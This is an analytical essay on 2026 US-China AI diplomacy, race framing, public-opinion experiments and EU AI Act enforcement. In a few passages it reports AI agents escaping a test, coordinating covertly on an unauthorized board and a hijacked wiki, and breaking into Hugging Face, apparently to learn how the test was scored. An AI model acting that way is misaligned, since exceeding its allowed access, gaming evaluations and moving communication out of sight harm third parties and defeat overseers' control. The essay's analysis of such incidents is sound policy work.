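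By September, AI had risen to the top of the agenda. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes this to concern about catastrophic risks to humanity. Bessent and He discussed AI in New York just before the summit. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on the subject within the two countries' trade negotiations. The 2024 meeting in Geneva had taken place outside those negotiations.

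The summit's results were modest. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI agreement seventh of eight. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

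The US and Chinese governments published nearly the same text about AI but used different names for the technology. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake. Xinhua's list still calls it AI. The White House uses its new term for every kind of AI, so the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not evidence that either government has accepted the warnings about systems far more capable than people.

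Neither text limits AI. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

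It is also unclear when either side would have to use the channel. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments had not explained which incidents were serious enough to require a notification or what it would contain. By mid-November they still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

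A working channel could still prevent a conflict if an AI accident looked like a state attack. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company. Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered an attack. A quick message that nobody had ordered it might keep the two countries from retaliating against each other, but a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. To be convincing, Washington would probably have to share records of what the agents did, and those records might reveal how the company's systems work.

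Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up that hotline in June 1963, and the agreement did not limit any weapons. The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed less than two months later, but negotiators had already been working on a test ban for years, whereas the 2026 channel has no comparable negotiation behind it.

### What became of the Hugging Face break-in

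In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

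The break-in is the kind of event that an incident channel might cover. Many Chinese companies publish models on Hugging Face, so Beijing would have had good reason to want a warning. But the AI provisions of the September agreement don't mention the break-in. They refer only to "incidents", and journalists supplied the examples. CBS News' report on the summit, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, links the phrase "AI-related incidents" to a story about more cases of worrying behavior at OpenAI.

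The order of events suggests that the break-in influenced the agreement but did not start the process. Officials were already considering AI talks in the spring, and Trump signed his order on evaluating advanced models in June, but the alert channel first appeared in September. According to Stan, the American side proposed alerts at the talks before the summit for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. Under that wording, a company's failure to control its own agents becomes a matter between states, though a case like Hugging Face might not qualify because the agents were apparently seeking test scores.

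California used the incident much more directly. On November 16 it sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot". The state named no foreign enemy and asked for no emergency powers, while the federal government tightened its chip controls against China the same day.

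### Different accounts of Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations for the third summit in a speech on November 10. He said the two sides would probably exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned his audience to have no illusions about the differences between them.

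Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19. Their governments have since given accounts of the results that agree only in part.

| Who | What they said about AI |
|---|---|
| **Xi, in China's official account** | The two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control |
| **Trump, in China's official account** | They should cooperate more in areas including farm products, energy and superintelligence |
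| **Trump, on NBC** | Both leaders favor at least "minimum guardrails", which they did not define |
| **Bessent, on CNBC** | They agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes |

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's remark, but only Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account includes Trump's remark about superintelligence. Neither account mentions guardrails or an agreement on military AI. China may well have accepted both, since they fit what Xi said about human control, but the public evidence for them comes from the American side.

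The NBC interview is a weak basis for a commitment. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump says the leaders did not discuss what "minimum" means, and that he opposes strong regulation and will not allow it. The article's quotations differ in places from those in Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so the exact words are uncertain.

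Bessent was more definite about military AI, but he described the rule in two ways. He said first that people should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Some warships have guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. The first wording would forbid this, but the second would probably allow it, along with most autonomous drones. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

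Even the weaker version goes further than the 2024 nuclear promise, because it also covers conventional war. It will be a form of restraint if both governments confirm it in writing, but for now it is closer to a reported intention.

Whether the new dialogue has met depends on what counts as a meeting. Bessent and He had their exchange in New York before the leaders formally created the dialogue, and Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen. Asked on October 8 for the date of the first formal session, Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible department, according to Beijing Daily. Neither Xinhua's accounts of Shenzhen nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks after returning home mentions a separate session.

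Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The danger is real, but an American company's agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, and a bigger American lead would not have prevented it.

### Companies propose limits of their own

In September 2026, before the Washington summit, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses them as a proposed slowdown. Because executives made these commitments, they do not count as restraint by a state, though a government could turn them into law. They also do not seem to have settled how far AI development should go, since OpenAI's leaders were still asking for agreed limits in November.

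On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The proposal revives part of OpenAI's 2023 position, when its leaders suggested that developers might limit how much AI's abilities grew each year.

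A limit needs something to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 has a perplexity of about 4.8, so it is roughly as uncertain as someone choosing among five equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would mean a minimum perplexity that models could not go below.

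The measure has some advantages for an agreement between rivals. A company could report its score without revealing how it trained the model. The score would reflect better algorithms as well as more chips, whereas a limit on computing power would miss the better algorithms. But somebody would have to choose the text and keep it secret, because a company that knew the text could train its model on it. Outsiders would also have to make sure the company submitted its best model.

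Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning. That training improves a model through trial and error on tasks, so the model can become a much better programmer without becoming much better at predicting text. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers shifted competition to warheads in much the same way.

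Publishing the figures was useful because it gave the two companies something specific to disagree about. A limit is still a long way off. American competitors that agree to hold back their products may need the government's approval under antitrust law, and an agreement among them alone would exclude the Chinese laboratories that officials cite as their reason for hurrying.

### Do racing and restraint run side by side?

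Governments have taken steps toward both restraint and racing, but racing has much stronger institutional backing. The U.S. Commerce Department can refuse export licenses and fine companies that break the rules, and the Energy Department has orders to build a national AI platform. The two countries have not published rules for the incident channel or the text of their understanding on military AI, and none of their summit agreements limits how capable a system either may train. American developers can still decline to share new models with the government before release.

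The two kinds of policy mostly concern different things, which limits the conflict between them. Both governments compete over AI capabilities, but they have begun to cooperate on warnings and on preventing a few uses that neither wants. Bessent argued that competition has nothing to do with keeping people involved in major military operations. He is probably right about that rule, since neither leader gains from a war that a machine starts. The argument would be much harder to make about a limit on training, because each side would have to give up something it wants.

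A more hopeful reading is that governments have to start with easy subjects. CBS News reports that analysts saw value in the September summit because its working groups might keep disputes from escalating, even though it produced no breakthrough. The United States and China had also been only considering talks, and about six months later at least one of them was describing a rule for military AI. But the chip controls grew stricter over the same period, and governments can talk about safety for years without slowing down.

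Both governments also act differently from how they speak. American officials talk about winning, but they proposed the alert system. China is restricting exports of its own AI, even though its officials talk about the common wealth of humanity. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The United States, which is hosting the summit, has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

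## Does framing cause the outcome?

Governments that talk about an AI race also tend to join one, but the talk may not be the cause. Realists, who explain state behavior mainly by power and fear of other states, would expect rivalry to produce both the talk and the racing. If AI offers a military advantage, officials in rival countries such as the United States and China will want to build it quickly and will also call it a matter of survival. On this view, a government that described AI in less alarming terms would still build the same data centers.

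Causation could also run the other way, with people who already want a policy using the race to promote it. Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who argued before a 2025 hearing that America should beat China through innovation and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang of Scale AI attended Trump's inauguration and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". The advertisement linked to a five-point plan for doing so.

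### What each account predicts

| What to look at | If framing drives policy | If rivalry and military value drive both | If officials use framing to sell a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order of events** | The language changes first, while the balance of power stays the same | Language and policy both follow a change in the technology or the rival's strength | The private decision comes before the public language |
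| **Same rivalry, different framing** | Policies differ | Policies are similar | Policies may be similar, with different justifications |
| **The threat turns out to be false** | The policy continues while people still believe in the threat | The policy weakens | Officials find a new justification |

Recent American policy gives only limited support to the idea that framing drives decisions. Biden issued his risk-based AI order in the same month that he tightened chip controls against China, and Trump's officials talked more harshly about the race but let China buy better chips. Domestic oversight of AI companies did change along with the language, but an election had brought in new people who wanted to change both.

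China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that renaming "safety" institutions was a substantive change, because "safety" implies a shared danger and "security" implies an advantage to protect. But Trump revoked Biden's AI order about five months before his administration renamed the American institute, so at least part of the policy change came before the new name, though talk of a race predates both.

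Rivalry was intense throughout these years, so it alone cannot explain why the White House loosened oversight in 2025 and then asked developers to share new models in 2026. A realist could attribute the change to the models' growing abilities, but realism becomes very hard to test if any new development can count as the material cause.

Judgments of military value also depend more on framing for AI than for most weapons. After Hiroshima, everyone could see what an atomic bomb did. Nobody has built superintelligence, so leaders who act on its military value are relying on somebody's prediction, which leaves more room for persuasion.

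### Zhang and Dafoe's experiment

Experiments can isolate a message's effect because researchers randomly choose who receives it. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran such an experiment in a 2018 survey for the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford, and published the results in 2019. According to GovAI's *Appendix A*, the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 American adults and matched them down to a representative sample of 2,000. The researchers registered their analysis in advance.

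All participants read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. One group read nothing else, and each of the other groups read one more message. All participants then rated two statements. One favored more investment in military AI "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race", and the other favored working hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages. GovAI's *Appendix B* contains the wording and the answers.

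| Further message | People | Agreed with more military investment | Agreed with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 510 | 49% | 49% |
| **Nationalist:** a leaked memo compares China's program to the Manhattan Project | 505 | 48% | 46% |
| **War risks:** Elon Musk warns that competition over AI is the likeliest cause of a third world war | 493 | 46% | 50% |
| **Common humanity:** Stephen Hawking warns that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but could also do good | 492 | 50% | 51% |

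GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that the messages did little to change people's preferences. The one exception was the war-risks message, which reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The change was small in absolute terms. On a scale from −2 to +2, the average answer fell by about 0.17, from roughly 0.6 to 0.45, and the share who disagreed with the investment rose from 14 to 20 percent. Testing three messages on two statements made six comparisons. If these were independent, chance alone would produce at least one "significant" result about a quarter of the time.

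The design also makes it hard to compare national framing with humanity framing. All participants, including the group given no further message, read about an arms race before answering. The war-risks and common-humanity messages opened with the same paragraph about accidents and loss of control, and differed only in the quotation at the end. The war-risks message, which had an effect, ended with Musk's quotation about a war that would endanger the participants' own country, so it was partly an appeal to national survival.

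Many participants saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. The correlation between their answers to the two statements was only −0.05.

### Experiments since then

Later studies have tested extinction warnings more directly, though mostly for other effects. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read dramatic warnings remained just as worried about present-day problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilized them least, while jobs and children mobilized them most. Neither result shows whether such warnings make people want to race.

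In *Beyond Killer Robots*, a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) found that people who thought AI was risky were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that some people regard military AI as a strategic necessity. In another multi-country study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people who thought AI was riskier more strongly preferred regulation that put safety ahead of innovation. Seeing AI as risky thus goes with support for both its military use and its regulation, but these correlations cannot show that the perception of risk came first.

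Messages about China seem to have more effect when they are not about AI. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* describes an experiment in which warnings about the Chinese threat shifted the foreign policy preferences of Democrats and Republicans in the same direction, regardless of who delivered them. The result supports the view that framing matters, but it fits poorly with the Copenhagen School's emphasis on the speaker's authority.

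Other experiments favor the realist explanation. Schweinberger (2022) ran parallel surveys in China and the United States and found support for the idea that citizens of a declining power are more critical of economic cooperation with a rising one. But researchers can only tell survey respondents about a shift in power, not cause one, so even this result partly reflects the effect of information.

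The most detailed evidence on racing comes from a game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but each unsafe choice raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

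Players took the unsafe option about as often when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60. Their opponents' behavior had much more influence. In the fullest statistical model, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 80 percent higher after an opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though that evidence is weaker. The researchers had not planned either analysis in advance.

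If governments behave like these players, warning them that AI is more dangerous will do less to encourage restraint than showing them that a rival is being careful. However, a setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, while a loss of control over AI could hurt everyone. The game also described the situation to every player as a race, so it cannot show how they would have behaved under another description.

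### From the public to leaders

American policy does not closely follow what the public says it wants. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Change Research reported that most voters in an April 2026 poll preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Jones (2026) reported a similar poll result in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, though a campaign group that wants AI rules paid for that poll. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) found that 72 percent of Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at six or more out of ten. Yet more Americans chose multinational or public-private partnerships than the US government when asked whom they would trust to manage advanced AI.

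Public opinion in China is harder to study, and the available polls do not fully fit the framing theory. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation. A realist would expect the two leading powers to support international regulation less than the others. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, students at elite Chinese universities ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction but leaned toward cooperation with the United States on AI safety. Support for cooperation may therefore not require much fear that AI will cause extinction.

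Leaders might respond to messages differently from the public. They have classified information and advisers who argue with one another, and they hear the same claims for years, whereas participants in an experiment read a paragraph once. Leaders also have to live with the results of their choices. But the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared experiments run on both elites and ordinary citizens, and Guntermann and Lenz report in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* that the effects differed significantly between the two groups in only 19 of 162 comparisons. That is reassuring, but samples of elites are often small, so real differences are easy to miss.

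Scholten and Zhirkov (2025), in *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy*, did find large differences between the public and officials. They asked 985 members of the public and 147 State Department employees which of two imaginary countries it would be more justified to attack. When a country was described as a democracy, the public was about 3 percentage points less likely to choose it, and the officials were 16 points less likely. When it was described as an American ally, the reductions were 6 and 21 points. If the same holds for AI, surveys of the public could understate how strongly officials react to a description of a threat.

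Researchers have rarely tested messages about AI on people in office. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) could find only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI. In the best experiment, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Compared with emails about the think tank itself, emails with a story increased engagement by 34 percent and emails with expert information by 28 percent.

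The Living Library describes an experiment that tested how state legislators responded to stories about AI. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Legislators engaged as much with an ethical framing as with an economic one. The experiment is good evidence that stories get politicians' attention, but it measured clicks and interest in a webinar, not votes. State legislators also have little say over relations with China.

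### What the records can add

Historians and political scientists can also use process tracing, which means reconstructing a decision step by step from records made at the time. If framing mattered, the records should show officials changing their minds after hearing an argument when little else had changed. If officials used framing only to justify a decision, the records should show that they had already made it. The American files on germ weapons from 1969 are closer to the second pattern, since Nixon's advisers discussed military usefulness in private while he spoke about mankind in public.

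Most documents that mention a threat are weak evidence that framing caused the outcome, because they would be likely to exist whether or not it did. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher starts out undecided and expects to find a memo about national survival in 80 percent of cases if framing mattered and 60 percent if it did not. Finding one raises the probability that framing mattered only from 50 to 57 percent. A record of an official reversing position straight after a briefing might turn up in 40 percent of cases if framing mattered and 5 percent if it did not. Finding that would raise the probability from 50 to 89 percent. Evidence that is much more likely if framing mattered is therefore more useful than a large number of speeches. For AI, the most useful records are mostly still secret.

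The missile gap is one of the better cases for thinking that language has an effect of its own, because the United States went ahead with its buildup after satellites had disproved the Soviet lead. But the Soviet Union was still a dangerous rival, which would have justified some of the new missiles.

A handful of weapons cases cannot show whether framing causes the outcome, because framing and military value usually changed together. Apart from the circularity in Sears's theory, his three detailed cases fit the realist explanation equally well. States agreed to ban germ weapons but not atomic bombs or AI, as the military value of each would predict. To test one explanation against the other, researchers need cases in which framing and military value predict different outcomes.

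| | Mainly fear of a rival or national advantage | Mainly fear of the weapon or of war |
|---|---|---|
| **Highly valued weapon** | Atomic bombs in 1946: racing | The INF Treaty in 1987: restraint |
| **Weapon of little value** | Nixon's decision on germ weapons in 1969: restraint | The Biological Weapons Convention in 1972: restraint for the United States |

Nixon's decision supports the realists, because his government gave up a weapon for national reasons once it seemed useless. Under the INF Treaty, both sides gave up missiles they valued after their leaders had come to fear nuclear war, which supports the framing explanation, although Gorbachev also wanted to save money. Two cases are far too few to establish whether framing causes the outcome.

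### How strong is each link?

| Link in the chain | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Stories about AI get politicians' attention** | Fairly high | The field experiment on state legislators, though stories about China had no clear advantage |
| **A short message changes what the public wants on AI** | Low | Zhang and Dafoe found one small effect |
| **Public opinion then determines policy** | Low | American policy has been looser than most voters say they want |
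| **Security language changes what leaders believe** | Moderate | Some officials adopted claims about AGI before the 2022 chip controls, but hardly anyone has tested this on national leaders |
| **Beliefs about a rival affect what a state builds** | High | The Manhattan Project and the missile gap |
| **One state's measures provoke a response** | Fairly high | The exchange of restrictions on chips and minerals, and the race game |
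| **Fear for humanity makes states limit a weapon they value** | Low | The INF Treaty is the best example, and it had other causes |

Framing and rivalry can also reinforce each other. Rendall and colleagues fear that race talk may push China into racing. If it did, the new Chinese program would be a material fact, and an American official who responded to it would be acting as realists expect.

The effect of security language on leaders' own beliefs matters most for the theory and is among the least studied, but it would be possible to test. Scholten and Zhirkov recruited State Department employees for their study through LinkedIn advertisements, and researchers could use the same method to compare the effects of messages about a race with China and messages about losing control of AI.

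## Governing AI as an ordinary risk

A government can regulate a dangerous technology without calling it a threat to survival. Badly made airliners and medicines can kill hundreds of people, and most countries regulate both industries through permanent agencies, technical standards and courts. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells want governments to treat AI in much the same way. Governments would first manage its dangers as risks and later move it into normal politics, where people weigh safety against other goods. Officials would not need to invoke a foreign enemy or the survival of humanity to justify regulating AI.

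### Tools from aviation and medicine

Airlines have to report accidents, and American pilots can also report near misses in confidence to a system that NASA has run since 1976. This lets investigators learn from mistakes that hurt nobody. AI developers could likewise report near misses in confidence, such as when an agent escapes from a test but causes no damage.

Drug companies face a stricter rule. They have to test a medicine and persuade a regulator that it is safe and effective before they can sell it. A similar license for AI would require a company to do the same before releasing a model. But a medicine has a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure, while people use a general AI model for thousands of things that nobody tested it for.

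Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harms that regulators have not thought of, but it works poorly for the largest ones. A safeguard that lowers the chance of a €1 trillion disaster by one in a thousand is worth €1 billion to society. A company with €100 billion to lose would value it at only €100 million, because it could never pay the rest of the damages. Many governments therefore require nuclear plant operators to carry insurance, and accept that the state will cover part of a very large accident.

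Regulators also have to decide how much safety to demand. A common rule is that companies must make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* applies this rule to AI. For example, a safeguard might cut the yearly chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. That saves an average of 0.9 lives a year, so if a regulator values preventing a death at €3 million, the safeguard is worth €2.7 million a year. If the original chance was only 1 in 100,000, the same proportional cut is worth €27,000 a year. Airlines can estimate such chances from millions of flights, but nobody has a comparable record for loss of control over AI, and informed people's estimates of that risk differ by much more than a factor of a hundred.

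### How the EU handles a catastrophic danger

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. It divides AI systems into four levels of risk. At the top level, it bans nine practices, such as social scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Separate rules cover general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, with extra duties for models that pose a "systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a systemic risk comes from a model's high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread at scale. As adopted in 2024, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

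The law includes the dangers that safety advocates warn about but does not rank them above other harms. *Recital 110*, on the European Commission's website, lists loss of control, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves alongside discrimination and disinformation. It does not mention an enemy or extinction, and the largest disaster it describes is a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city".

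Suppose a company develops a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus. The law would deal with it in these steps:

1. The company has to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risk it finds. It also has to protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack.
2. If something serious goes wrong, the company has to tell the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes reports that explain the root cause and include any relevant data on near misses, much like an air accident report.
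3. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a danger. Under *Article 92*, the office can then evaluate the model itself or send in outside experts, and the Commission can ask for access to the source code.
4. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can ask the company for better safeguards. *Article 93* also lets it restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding.
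5. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million.

Nobody has to declare an emergency. The law counts as restraint because it limits what European companies can sell and even how European police can use live facial recognition. But it does not require companies to get a license before releasing a general-purpose model.

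The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages. In July 2026 the EU passed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that delayed some rules and added a new ban. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| **February 2025** | The first eight bans |
| **August 2025** | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
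| **August 2, 2026** | The Commission's powers to investigate those developers, order changes and fine them |
| **December 2, 2026** | A ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent |
| **December 2, 2027** | Rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications |
| **August 2, 2028** | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

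The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers whose models pose a systemic risk received additional questions. The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

An early test of incident reporting involves OpenAI, whose agents took over a disused German wiki in spring 2026 and used it to send each other messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the European Commission confirmed receiving a report but would not say when it arrived. If OpenAI waited for months, the Commission's response will show other companies how seriously to take the deadline.

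Officials also disagree about how the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a corporate blog post. But a Commission official told reporters that companies had told the Commission about such incidents before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

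### What ordinary politics protects

Under ordinary law, officials have to keep justifying their decisions. When the Commission asks for access to a model, it must give its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline, and a company can challenge a fine in court. Legislators can also rebalance safety and cost, as they did with the delay in the Omnibus. Many people thought the delay was a mistake, but they could see who had voted for it. An emergency program that classifies its evidence gives the public much less information with which to challenge its decisions.

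This approach also divides power among the Commission, national regulators, scientists, legislators and judges, which partly addresses Hobson and Corry's fear of a global security elite. But risk regulation can be oppressive too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that it can make insecurity seem permanent and encourage people to monitor themselves.

Rivals have less reason to feel threatened when AI is governed as an ordinary risk. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever it has its headquarters, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Chinese and French developers have the same duties, and neither country's army gains an advantage. The rules can still cause trade disputes, because many leading developers are American and some American politicians cite European regulation as an example of what to avoid.

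The AI Act shows that a large group of democracies can address catastrophic risks through ordinary law, but it is weak evidence that the two leading powers, the United States and China, would do the same. A realist could fairly object that the EU gives up less through restraint than they would, because it has few companies at the frontier.

### Delay, halts and named rivals

The most obvious weakness of this approach is that it is slow. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, during which the models improved a great deal. When its enforcement powers took effect, the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their point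 of contact for enforcement, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

The Omnibus is weaker evidence of slow regulation than it looks. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have technical standards before the high-risk rules took effect. The Omnibus delayed the rules for software used in areas like hiring and credit scoring, but not enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models.

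Ordinary regulation can sometimes justify a halt, although critics doubt this too. In March 2019, after a second crash of Boeing's 737 MAX, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days, and American regulators kept it grounded for about twenty months. They did this without treating Boeing as an enemy. But 346 people had already died, and the grounding affected only one type of aircraft. A halt to advanced AI might have to come before the first disaster, on evidence that many experts dispute, and apply to every company at once.

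The EU's powers fall well short of that. The Commission could take a model off the European market but could not stop its developer from training a more powerful one in Texas. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the law does not cover research and development before a model's release. A company that kept its most dangerous model for its own use might therefore avoid much of the law.

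An international inspectorate would be harder still. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think reporting duties fit within normal politics, but that a system to register, monitor and control all AI above a certain capability would probably require governments to first treat AI as a security matter. Aviation is a partial counterexample, since the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries oversee their airlines. But those audits don't cover military aircraft, whereas AI inspectors would have to enter computing centers that governments consider strategic.

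Finally, a government can set ordinary rules aside once it names a rival. In the United States, the reporting duties Biden imposed lasted only until Trump took office. European governments excluded AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes from their law in the last stage of negotiations, according to Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law. A European army that believed it was losing a race could build such a system without following any of the law's rules.

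### Can AI leave the security agenda?

Washington and Beijing already treat parts of AI as a security matter, so governing it as an ordinary risk would require moving some of it back into ordinary politics. In *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, the political scientist Lene Hansen distinguishes four ways an issue can leave the security agenda.

| Route | What happens | What it could mean for AI | Main problem |
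|---|---|---|---|
| **Stabilization** | Rivals accept each other as legitimate and stop treating every dispute as a threat, though the conflict remains | The United States and China treat each other's civilian AI as ordinary competition | It tends to protect whoever is already in power |
| **Replacement** | A new threat takes the old one's place | Officials worry less about AI and more about quantum computers | The rivalry continues in another field |
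| **Rearticulation** | Leaders resolve the grievances behind the threat | The two countries agree on limits that both can check | Someone may revive the old grievances |
| **Silencing** | The issue drops out of discussion while some people remain in danger | Governments stop mentioning loss of control without making it less likely | Nobody is working on the danger |

Silencing is easy to mistake for success. In Hansen's example, aid programs in Sierra Leone after the civil war treated male fighters as a danger to the peace and paid to help them return to civilian life. The programs classed women who had fought as victims or camp followers, and so gave them less help.

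Mikhail Gorbachev tried rearticulation in the Arctic. In October 1987 he gave a speech in Murmansk, near the main bases of the Soviet Northern Fleet, proposing a nuclear-free zone in northern Europe, limits on naval activity, and cooperation on science, shipping and the environment. Western governments showed little interest in the naval limits but were much more receptive to the civilian proposals. Arctic countries set up a joint science committee in 1990 and the Arctic Council in 1996, and they kept military security out of the council's mandate. Cooperation grew for a quarter of a century while both sides kept nuclear submarines in the region. After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the other seven members suspended their work with Russia in the council.

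The Arctic case suggests that rivals can take part of an issue off the security agenda without settling the military part. AI would be harder to divide, because civilian and military models may run on the same chips, whereas fisheries and submarines are easy to tell apart. Hansen notes that the Soviet Union's economic and political failure may have pushed Gorbachev toward this policy, and neither Washington nor Beijing is under comparable pressure to give up the contest. Stabilization therefore seems the most realistic route for now, and the AI incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026 could be a small part of it.

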